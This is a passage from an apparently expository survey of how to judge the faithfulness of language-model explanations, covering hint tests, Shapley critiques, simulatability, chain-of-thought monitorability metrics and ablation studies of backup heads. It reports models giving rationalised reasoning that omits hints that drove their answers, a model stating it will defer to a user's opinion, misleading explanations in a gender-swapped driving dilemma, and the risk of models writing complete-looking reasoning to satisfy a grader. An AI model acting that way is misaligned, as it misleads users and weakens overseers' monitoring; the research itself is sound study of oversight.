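Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the same question with the hint. Let $c$ be the chain of thought the model wrote without the hint, and $c_h$ one it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

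$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect comes from substituting the new reasoning while leaving the hint out. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero in all three small models, and in some cases larger than the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, which give the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. In Qwen3 32B, reasoning written with a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

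Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can carry some of the hint's influence. In one example, a model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to remain unobstructed, which let it argue for the hinted option. The argument was a rationalisation, but it helped to produce the answer. An indirect effect above zero shows that the reasoning contributed to the answer, but not that it would have been sufficient on its own.

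Most of these explanations would still fail the any-sufficient-pathway standard if the pathway has to start with the prompt. Because the hint changed the answer, it is a necessary part of every sufficient pathway, and these explanations omit it. They can pass only if the pathway starts with the written reasoning, but then they explain how the model got from its argument to its answer, not why it made that argument.

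Zaman and Srivastava distinguish two reasons an explanation may omit a hint. The model may use several pathways and describe one that doesn't involve the hint, which makes the explanation *non-exhaustive*. Or it may use a single pathway that depends on the hint but leave the hint out of its description, which makes the explanation *incomplete* in a narrower sense. Under this standard, a non-exhaustive explanation passes if the pathway it describes was sufficient, but an incomplete one fails because it leaves out part of the only pathway used. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their methods cannot tell these cases apart, and that doing so would require experiments in which researchers know which pathways are active.

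### Asking the model again

If models omit hints because explanations have to be short, asking repeatedly should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question and kept the $n$ responses that gave the hinted answer. If $m$ of these acknowledge the hint, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one acknowledgement is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

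With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With the other hints, it barely rose for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, at least for the professor hint.

The measure is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it rises with $k$ even when a model acknowledges the hint only occasionally. If 10% of responses mention the hint, a sample of 16 will include at least one mention about 80% of the time, although nine in ten explanations omit it. They reply that the measure would have risen for every kind of hint if acknowledgements were random. But the measure would barely rise for a hint that the model randomly acknowledges once in a thousand responses.

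Another concern is errors by the judge, a small language model (gpt-oss-20b) that classified whether each explanation acknowledged the hint. It agreed with human annotators on 80 of 100 explanations, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of those the annotators found. These rates imply that about 16 of the 100 explanations acknowledged the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the annotators on about 84.

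Zaman and Srivastava disclose this, and they repeated the filler and unlearning tests on explanations that contained no words from the hint, with similar results. They didn't repeat the faithful@$k$ test, which is especially sensitive to false acknowledgements because one is enough for a set of $k$ responses to pass. The judge wrongly credited about 11% of the explanations that didn't acknowledge the hint. If such mistakes were independent, a set of 16 such explanations would include at least one mistake about 84% of the time. The flat results for metadata and black squares show that the judge can't have been wrong that often for every hint, but the figure for Gemma should be checked with a better judge.

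### Listing the sufficient sets

In the worked example, the minimal sets sufficient for "Austin" are {recall} and {derivation}, neither of which includes the cue. An explanation passes if it covers either set.

A branch of research that explains classifiers by formal logic works with the same kind of list, but for inputs instead of pathways. Suppose a classifier $f$ receives an input $v$. A set $S$ of its features is sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take:

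$$x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

An *abductive explanation*, or sufficient reason, is a minimal set of features that guarantees the answer whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one such set and *irrelevant* otherwise. Requiring the answer to hold for all values of the other features is stricter than an ablation test, which uses only one replacement for whatever it removes.

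The same research also lists *contrastive explanations*, which are minimal sets of features that can change the prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) explain in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that this list and the list of minimal sufficient sets determine each other, because every set on one list shares at least one member with every set on the other. For "Austin", the only minimal way to prevent the answer is to switch off both recall and derivation. For 36 + 59, the only minimal sufficient set contains both pathways, so switching off either one prevents the answer. The lists therefore distinguish these two cases, even though Shapley values give each pathway one half in both.

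The list of sufficient sets also depends on the cutoff. At a margin of 4, the list would be {recall} and {derivation, cue}, so the cue would become relevant.

### The case against Shapley values

With the original cutoff, the cue is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 0.5 on the margin. Huang and Marques-Silva object to this kind of result in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They found classifiers in which irrelevant features had non-zero Shapley values and relevant features had values of zero. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that such cases exist for any number of features above two or three.

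Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an especially simple example with two inputs.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Suppose both inputs are 1. The first is sufficient for the output of 1, and the second is irrelevant. SHAP's value for a set of inputs is the average output when those inputs are fixed and the others vary. The average is 0.75 with neither input fixed, 1 with only the first fixed, 1.25 with only the second fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing the first input raises the average by 0.25 if the second is still free but lowers it by 0.25 if the second is already fixed, so the first input's Shapley value is zero. Fixing the second input raises the average by 0.5 if the first is still free and leaves it unchanged if the first is already fixed, so the second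 input's Shapley value is 0.25. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to the irrelevant input.

In a follow-up, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) extended the argument beyond yes-or-no classifiers. They also showed that the smallest input changes that alter the prediction never include an irrelevant feature, so a person looking for such a change could waste time on irrelevant features that SHAP ranks highly.

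These examples show what can happen, but not how often it happens in trained models. They also depend on equating importance with membership in a minimal sufficient set. Someone who cares about the margin could reply that the cue's 0.5 is correct, because the cue strengthens derivation when recall is off. That reply is less convincing for the two-input example, where the first input's effects are real but cancel out. Such cancellation cannot happen in the worked example, because switching on a pathway never lowers the margin. Any pathway in a minimal sufficient set therefore has a positive Shapley value there.

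The critics later traced the problem to SHAP's value function rather than the Shapley formula. Létoffé and colleagues propose assigning 1 to any sufficient set of features and 0 to any other set. They prove that a feature's score is then zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. In the two-input example, the first input gets 1 and the second gets 0. For pathways, this is the all-or-nothing value function, which lowers the cue's score from 0.5 to zero.

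In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) built nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores. It is difficult to prove that a set of features is sufficient in a complex model, so the tool only checks whether any example in a sample contradicts the set's sufficiency. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tables of data and a set of handwritten digits, giving both tools the same samples, and found essentially no correlation. This shows that the two scores measure different things, but which is better still depends on whether one accepts sufficiency as the goal. Marques-Silva was still defending both the critique and the corrected scores in a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

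### Naming only the respectable route

Suppose a hiring model rejects an applicant through two pathways, each sufficient on its own. One detects that she lacks a required licence, and the other responds to her gender. An explanation that mentions only the licence passes the any-sufficient-pathway standard. The standard would also pass any other explanation that leaves out a discriminatory pathway, as long as it names a respectable one that is sufficient. This objection is reconstructed from the definition rather than quoted from a particular critic, but it is the most serious problem with the standard.

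The explanation is true, but it could badly mislead the applicant. She might get the licence, apply again and be rejected because of her gender. She couldn't work out from one sufficient set what would have to change, but she could from a contrastive explanation, because it includes both the licence and her gender. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that people can use such explanations to learn how to get a different decision.

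The evidence that models are more likely to mention respectable influences is mixed. Gemma acknowledged the professor but hardly ever the metadata, which suggests that its omissions aren't random. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models treat a human recommendation as worth acknowledging. But in Young's larger test, models acknowledged an answer key obtained through unauthorised access more often than a professor's opinion. In both tests, the hints changed the answer, so neither result shows what models do when a respectable pathway would have been enough.

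A defender of the standard could add a rule against selective omission, which is also a reconstruction. Under it, when several pathways are sufficient, the choice of which to mention must not depend on how each would look to the reader. If the hiring model chose at random whether to cite the licence or gender, the chance that at least one of ten explanations of such rejections mentioned gender would be more than 99.9%. Someone who audits many decisions would soon discover the second pathway.

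Repeated sampling is better for testing this rule than for showing that any single explanation is faithful. If both the professor and the metadata influence a model's answers, but its responses sometimes mention the professor and never the metadata, its omissions follow a pattern. An auditor would still need to establish that both pathways were active and sufficient, since a model might mention one more often because it uses that one more often.

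The rule applies to a model's pattern of explanations, so no single explanation can be shown to break it. The rejected applicant sees only her own explanation, and choosing at random which pathway to name would still conceal the role of her gender half the time. To protect her, the model would have to disclose certain kinds of pathway whenever they run, even when another pathway is sufficient. For those pathways, the standard would become a threshold standard with a threshold close to zero.

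## The view that explanations should be judged by behaviour alone

The rejected applicant who hears only about her missing licence will wrongly expect the hiring model to accept her once she has one. The behavioural standard is to judge explanations by what they help people predict or detect, so her mistake counts against the explanation. A tester can check for such mistakes without first finding the model's pathways. The tester adds the licence to the application, asks someone who has read the explanation what the model will decide, and compares that guess with the model's decision.

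### The case for setting mechanism aside

The other standards all need a list of pathways, and researchers may be unable to settle on one because ablation methods can disagree about the same neurons. If two descriptions of the mechanism fit the evidence equally well, researchers can still ask which explanation better helps readers predict the model's behaviour or catch its mistakes. Even Barez and colleagues defend completeness partly because it helps people predict what a model does, and the behavioural standard directly tests whether people can make those predictions.

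Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give a similar reason for measuring monitorability instead of faithfulness. They argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly until a model's internal computation can be fully interpreted as a reasoning process, which is not yet possible. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, keep the word "faithful" but apply it to explanations that help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. Neither group claims that mechanism is irrelevant, so the strict view that only behaviour matters is a reconstruction from their measures.

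Herrewijnen and colleagues nearly adopt this view. They argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit the explanations that language models give of themselves. They reject the Model Assumption and two other assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg listed. The first is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, but removing a comma can change a language model's answer. The second is that parts of the input contribute independently. Testers rely on this when they delete words and check whether the prediction changes, but a language model may still predict a sentiment after they delete every word that expresses one.

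They propose that researchers also evaluate *actionability*, how much an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and researchers could test whether doctors make better decisions with this help than without it. Asking doctors whether they like the explanations would not be enough, since people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

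But Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", because acting on an unfaithful explanation isn't safe. Their position has a problem if existing tests can't establish that an explanation is faithful, because the doctor then can't tell which explanations are safe to act on. Dropping the faithfulness requirement would solve this problem, and an argument that the doctor can check against the patient's records is useful however the model reached its diagnosis, although it is then evidence about the patient rather than the model.

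### Measuring how well an explanation predicts

*Simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. Mayne and colleagues measure it in five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question that differs in some way, called a counterfactual.
3. A predictor, usually another language model, sees the original question, the model's answer and the counterfactual, and guesses how the model will answer the counterfactual.
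4. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The model answers the counterfactual, which settles whether each guess was right.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same pair of guesses to compare a model's own explanations with lists of influential input features put into words.

The simplest score is the rise in the predictor's accuracy. But a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can improve by only 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the room for improvement. With $a_0$ as the accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ as the accuracy with it, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

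$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

Suppose the predictor gets 70 of 100 counterfactuals right without the explanation and 79 with it. The explanation removes 9 of 30 errors, so the gain is 0.3. A rise from 90 to 93 also gives 0.3, because it removes 3 of 10 errors. If the explanation lowers the predictor's score from 70 to 64, the gain is −0.2.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whom a self-driving car should spare. Most counterfactuals were real records from the same data set that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Using real records avoids both the strange text that random insertions produce and the need for planted hints, which newer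 models follow less often.

Explanations helped for all 18 models. Averaged over five predictors, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy. The gain depended heavily on the subject, averaging 6.0% for the self-driving dilemmas and 42.8% for diabetes.

Such gains could come from any sensible account of the question, whether or not it describes the model that answered. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family.

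| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped predict its answers better than another model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The result supports that claim, but the advantage is small. The other model's explanation produced about 88% to 95% of the gain, although that model had no access to the computation being explained. The two models may decide in similar ways, or the explanation may just remind the predictor of what usually matters. The source of the help is unimportant to someone who only wants to predict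 the answers, but most of the score is weak evidence about which pathways ran.

The averages also include explanations that badly mislead. For the ten models with published figures, all five predictors were wrong after reading between 5.8% and 15.1% of the explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

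### Predictors that do not need the explanation

Replacing human readers with language models makes these tests affordable but adds a source of error. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, one predictor scored above 70% on several data sets. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test examples, so a predictor that always gave the correct class would have scored 50%. The predictor evidently made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers. Adding explanations changed its predictions only slightly.

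Poché and colleagues found that replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the predictor has to learn from the explanations what each label means, favours explanations that reveal the labels' meanings. A dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon", scored best, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including a dummy of this kind in every such test, using several predictors, and testing more often on the model's errors.

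Normalised gain avoids part of the problem because it subtracts the predictor's performance without the explanation, and the predictor is given the original answer both with and without it. But a low gain could mean either that the explanation contained little information or that the predictor ignored the information it contained.

### Training explanations to predict

If explanations are meant to predict behaviour, the accuracy of those predictions can also be a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model reads these and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that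 the second model predicts correctly. Training then makes the reasoning that led to a correct prediction more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. The method does not penalise a model for deferring to the professor, as long as its reasoning includes that influence.

The score is the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers that a monitor catches and the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone, so a monitor that always raises the alarm scores zero. For gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by 31 to 48 points across four data sets after training. On one of them, the monitor caught 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks she was not. After training, the model's reasoning contains the conclusion that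 eating it was inconsiderate, followed by a statement that the model will go along with the user's opinion.

Training on more general counterfactuals, such as the same question about a different substance, improved prediction by only about 2 points. On two of the four data sets, that improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning becoming more informative. The skill learned from cues carried over to new cues, but not to general counterfactuals or to cues that argue *against* an option. With Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A model that had learned to report whatever moved its answer should have improved on both, so the training may have taught it something narrower, such as recognising and acknowledging endorsements.

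### Monitorability, legibility and coverage

*Monitorability* requires less than general prediction. Someone who reads the explanation need only be able to detect one particular property of the model's behaviour, such as giving in to a user's wishes. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) measures it by adding a cue to some prompts and having a monitor judge, from the chain of thought alone, whether the cue influenced the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation.

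The difficulty is that the model might sometimes have given the cued answer anyway. Let $p_1$ be how often it gives that answer with the cue and $p_0$ how often without it. The cue then accounts for at least a share $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the cued answers. If the rates are 60% and 20%, that share is two thirds, and a good monitor should flag at least two thirds of them. A monitor that flags half gets ½ ÷ ⅔ = 0.75 for detection, where the maximum is 1. The final score is

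$$\text{detection} \times \sqrt{t_0\, t_1}$$

where $t_0$ is how often the monitor correctly raises no alarm when the cue is absent, and $t_1$ is how often it does so when the cue is present but the model gives another answer. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.675.

The measure excludes questions where the cue doesn't make the cued answer more common. It would therefore miss the cue's influence in the worked example, as a hint test would.

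Emmons and colleagues wanted a method that takes less effort and needs no planted cues. They have a language model grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for *legibility*, which is whether a person can follow the text, and for *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They include only correct answers to difficult problems, on the theory that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve these, whereas on an easy problem the text may play no part in reaching the answer. Converted to percentages, the scores of five models ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% for legibility and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage.

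Coverage resembles the any-sufficient-pathway standard, because one complete route to the answer is enough. In an example from the grading instructions, a model has to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. In its reasoning, the model uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 5, then labels this wrong and computes 2.92 from an invented law. Its final answer is 5, and the reasoning gets full marks for coverage because it contains the correct derivation.

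Unlike that standard, coverage doesn't require the route to have been running inside the model. The instructions describe the required reasoning both as what "the model needed" and as what the user would have needed, but a grader who sees only text can check only the user's version. On an easy sum, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 would get full marks. Emmons and colleagues accept this limit and distinguish coverage from faithfulness. They also advise against training models to score well on coverage, since a model could learn to write complete-looking reasoning for the grader. Training on a predictor's success carries a similar risk, although there the model's actual answers provide a check.

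### When the measures come apart

Simulatability can fall while monitorability mostly holds up. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three small models to reason in fewer words, using several methods and length limits, and compared the 15 resulting versions with the originals. Simulatability, measured by normalised gain, fell significantly in 11 of the 15. In tests of whether models adapt their answers to a user's views, no monitorability score fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. On medical questions with misleading cues, most versions lost 0.1 or less, but each model lost more than 0.2 under the tightest limit. A model can still say briefly that the user's politics influenced its answer, but it needs more room to describe everything that matters to a diagnosis.

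Changes in normalised gain correlated more strongly with changes in how consistently a model answered the same question (0.87) than with changes in the length of its reasoning (0.46). For example, before training, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes in every patient with diabetic glucose levels and in almost nobody else. After one kind of training, it diagnosed diabetes in 91% of its answers about those patients, about half of its answers about prediabetic patients, and a quarter of its answers about people with normal levels. Its reasoning still emphasised glucose, but the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

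It is debatable whether the explanations got worse in this case. Readers could no longer use them to predict the model's answers, and an explanation could at least have included a warning that the decision was close to a guess. But no explanation can enable readers to predict how an inconsistent model will answer on a particular occasion. A fairer score would compare the gain with the largest gain any predictor could achieve. Mayne and colleagues calculated this maximum for two models with almost equal gains. Qwen3-32B achieved 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, or 46% of its maximum, and Gemma 3 27B achieved 34.9% out of 91.0%, or 38%.

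More troublingly, on counterfactuals that changed a model's answer, reading the original models' reasoning made predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate, although a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10 points. The overall benefit therefore came from cases where the answer stayed the same. In one pair, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes. Olmo3-7B's reasoning about the low-risk patient dismissed genetics and called glucose the main factor. After reading it, all three predictors wrongly expected the same answer for the medium-risk patient. Without the reasoning, all three had been right. The reasoning named what was probably the strongest factor, as the dominant-pathway standard requires, but misled predictors about a weaker factor that decided the second case.

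### Dividing credit among statements

Shapley values can still be used here, with statements rather than pathways as the players. The value of a set of statements is the predictor's accuracy when it reads only those statements. This combination is a reconstruction from related methods. *SalaMAnder* (2025) estimates Shapley values for the mathematical expressions in chain-of-thought examples, and a method in *BottleHumor* (2025) estimates them for the sentences of a prompt. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) uses descriptions of a situation as the players and the correctness of the resulting explanation as the value.

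Suppose the model explains its answer, "Austin," with three statements: it remembered that Austin goes with Dallas (R), it worked out the answer from Dallas being in Texas (D), and the earlier mention of Texas helped (C). The counterfactual questions are about other cities, and some come after a mention of the wrong state. The accuracies are invented.

| Statements the predictor reads | Accuracy |
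|---|---|
| None, R, C, or R and C | 60% |
| D, or R and D | 80% |
| D and C | 90% |
| R, D and C | 90% |

D adds 20 points if it comes before C and 30 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 25. C adds nothing before D and 10 points after it, so it gets 5. R gets zero. Dividing by the 40 points of possible improvement gives shares of the normalised gain of 62.5% for D and 12.5% for C, which add up to the full explanation's 75%.

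Recall contributed most to the original answer, but the statement about recall does not help this reader, because a memory about Dallas gives no information about Oakland. An explanation can therefore be best when judged by how much the pathways it describes contributed to the answer, yet poor when judged by how much its statements help a reader predict. The calculation could also identify the harmful part of a misleading explanation. In the diabetes case, the sentence dismissing genetic risk might get a negative value. But a false statement can get a positive value if it happens to suggest the right guesses.

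The choice of value function matters again when statements duplicate each other. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes two redundant cues in a model's input. Removing one lowers the model's probability for its answer only from 0.989 to 0.943, but lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, because log-odds don't flatten out near certainty. Similarly, if two statements each make a predictor nearly certain, removing one would barely change the predictor's probability. Delaunay also found that log-odds identified redundant pairs more reliably, but identified pairs that work only together less reliably.

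### False accounts that predict well

A false explanation can pass any behavioural test that covers only inputs for which it correctly predicts the model's output. Suppose a model bases its diagnoses on the hospital named in each patient's records, but its explanations cite the severity of the patient's symptoms. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases, someone who uses the explanations to predict the model's diagnoses will usually be right. The predictions will fail for milder cases when that hospital starts to admit them.

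A defender of the behavioural standard can reply that the test was too narrow and should have included mild cases from that hospital. This reply is partly right, because any false account that would mislead someone in practice must give a wrong prediction on some input. But the tester has to think of that input. Mayne and colleagues use real records to avoid absurd combinations, but such records also contain few of the unusual combinations that would expose the error. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average over these records may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

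Testing a wider range of inputs doesn't help in judging Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1, because the explanation fits every sum the model gets right. A predictor would guess the model's answers to those sums even without the explanation, so the explanation can't improve the predictions, and the behavioural standard, measured this way, provides no evidence for or against it.

The defender might accept this and say that the difference doesn't matter to anyone who only wants sums. It could matter to a developer who plans to retrain or edit the model, because the effect of a change depends on how the model computes its answer. The two accounts predict the same answers on ordinary inputs, but they predict different answers if the developer replaces the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "2 plus 1". If the model were carrying, the ones would now make 3 with nothing to carry,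 and the answer would become 83. If a separate pathway estimates a sum near 92, the answer should become 93.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that models be trained for self-consistency, which includes agreement between what a model says about itself and what it does. The proposal also applies to a model's descriptions of its own workings. In one example, a researcher takes internal activity from a prompt about Rome and inserts it while the model completes "Paris is the capital of". The model's description is consistent if it correctly explains how the output changes, for example from "France" to "Italy".

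This is still a behavioural test in form, because the output is behaviour. But the researcher has to choose which components to overwrite, and a description that predicts the results has to be about those components. In the worked example, a behavioural standard with these tests would favour naming both recall and derivation, because knowing about both predicts when "Austin" appears better than knowing about recall alone. A threshold standard can require the same two pathways. It would also have to determine what counts as a separate pathway.

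## Whether pathway contributions can be measured in real models

Every standard except the behavioural one requires researchers to measure what each pathway contributes. The worked example skipped this step by using invented numbers. In a real model, the measurements may depend on the method, but whether an explanation passes shouldn't depend on which reasonable method researchers choose. The first major disagreement between the behavioural standard and the others is whether researchers can meet that condition.

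### Two groups of heads in GPT-2

The GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences with the right name is a useful test case because researchers already know many of its backup heads. Gong and colleagues studied three name-mover heads, which they call primary, and the eight documented backups. They measured the margin with each group's output set to zero separately and with both set to zero together.

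| Heads switched off | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2.57 |
| Three primary heads | 2.29 |
| Eight backup heads | 2.27 |
| All eleven | 1.27 |

Switching off the primary heads lowers the margin by only 0.28, while switching off all eleven heads together lowers it by 1.30. When Gong and colleagues switched off the eleven heads one at a time, the drops added up to 0.67, so the joint drop is 1.9 times the sum of the individual drops.

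These four margins are enough to calculate Shapley values for the two groups of heads, though Gong and colleagues don't do so. The primary heads add 1.00 to the margin when the backups are off and 0.28 when the backups are on, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.64. The backups add 1.02 and 0.30, which average 0.66. The interaction is −0.72, meaning that each group adds 0.72 less when the other is on, so the groups largely duplicate each other.

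In the intact model, the primary heads directly add 2.52 to the margin and the backups add 0.57, so the primary heads clearly dominate by this measure. By Shapley values the groups tie, since the gap of 0.02 is smaller than the variation in these margins between samples of prompts. An explanation that mentioned only the primary heads' computation would therefore pass the dominant-pathway standard if direct contributions were used, but with Shapley values there would be no clearly dominant pathway to mention.

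The measures disagree because the backups change their behaviour when the primary heads are off. Their direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and the Shapley calculation includes this rise in their share, although it didn't happen in the run that produced the answer. Gong and colleagues limited the effect by holding the backups at their normal output while removing the primary heads. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, bringing the total drop to 0.85, three times the original 0.28. The larger figure seems more relevant for explaining what happened in one run, while 0.28 is the right one for predicting what would happen if the primary heads failed.

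Much of the computation happens outside even these two groups. With all eleven heads turned off, half the margin remains. The other 133 heads together lower the margin by 0.77 in the intact model but raise it by 0.39 once the primary heads are turned off. That change of 1.16 is slightly larger than the backups' increase of 1.11, so about half of the direct compensation came from heads outside both groups.

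### Finding dormant backups

None of the four standards requires an explanation to mention a backup pathway that stayed dormant. Researchers still need to find such backups, because they distort the ablation tests used to measure the other pathways' contributions.

Gong and colleagues use a small constructed system to prove that tests of single components in the intact model can miss these backups. Suppose the output is 1 whenever a primary component is on, and equals the activity of a backup, B, when the primary is off. Another component, N, never affects the output. In normal running, the primary is on, and B and N are both active at a level of 1. Switching off or slightly changing either B or N leaves the output at 1, so ablation scores and gradients are zero for both. B's role is visible only when the primary is off. Switching off B then changes the output from 1 to 0, while switching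 off N still changes nothing.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, follows from this example. It measures how much ablating each head changes the model's output, repeats the measurement with the primary heads removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grew. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5.

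| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablate each head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based method in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Ablate each head after removing the primary heads | 0.76 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.94 |

Although the method scores 0.94, its top eight heads include only four of the eight documented backups, and its top 20 include about six. The score also depends on which heads are removed. It fell to about 0.40 when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so someone who wants a complete list of pathways has to know some of them already.

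The proof is also limited to scores computed from each component separately. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the primary heads, with nothing ablated, scored 0.93. Comparing components in the intact model can therefore reveal some backups, but this ranking was much worse at picking a set of heads whose removal reproduced the effect of removing the real backups.

Evidence beyond the documented backups is weaker. Across 12 tests in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between a head's score and the amount of repair it carried averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads mattered more than randomly chosen ones once the primary heads were removed. But in three of those models, choosing the next-strongest heads of the same type as the primary ones worked better.

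### Gradient scores under redundancy

Gradients are popular because they avoid ablating components one by one. They measure how strongly the output, or the model's error, would respond to a small change in a component. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) tested gradient rankings on small four-layer models trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. For reversal, the correlation between a component's gradient and the accuracy lost by ablating it was 0.72. For sorting, the correlation averaged 0.27 over ten models and was −0.18 in one of them.

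Ye calls components "gradient bloats" if they rank much higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, ablating one bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint drop as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this figure divides the joint drop by the average drop for one component rather than by the sum of the individual drops. The models had three or four such attention heads on average, so the sum would be about 11 points and the ratio closer to four.

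Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components, which is right if the goal is to find a single component whose removal alone would break the model. But the components were critical as a group, and gradients ranked them highly while one-at-a-time ablation ranked them low. Ye treated the ablation ranking as the correct answer, but it may be the less accurate of the two for crediting redundant pathways. Gradients aren't a general solution either, since they give a perfectly dormant backup a score of zero.

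### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers can measure every combination of components instead of relying on one-at-a-time tests. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz did this for groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets. An exact Shapley calculation for 12 neurons uses the same 4,096 measurements, although Yavuz analysed them in other ways.

Two ablation methods gave conflicting results in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with their activity on other capital-city questions, the margin barely changed. The neurons were almost equally active on every question, so the model depended on their signal, but the signal didn't appear to be specific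 to Paris.

A Shapley calculation based on zeros would divide a 27% drop among these neurons, while one based on replacement would have almost nothing to divide. Replacement looks better suited to explaining why the model answered "Paris", because it ignores activity that is the same whatever the question. But replacement can hide an influence that matters. If a model always leaned towards the first option, the pathway responsible might be equally active on every question, and swapping in its activity from another question would not reveal it.

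Yavuz then used questions that combine two facts, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with their activity on a question about the intermediate step alone, such as who the main character is. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, and often a few of the neurons were enough. The table shows how often overwriting all 12 changed the answer, and in how many of those cases two non-overlapping subsets could each change it.

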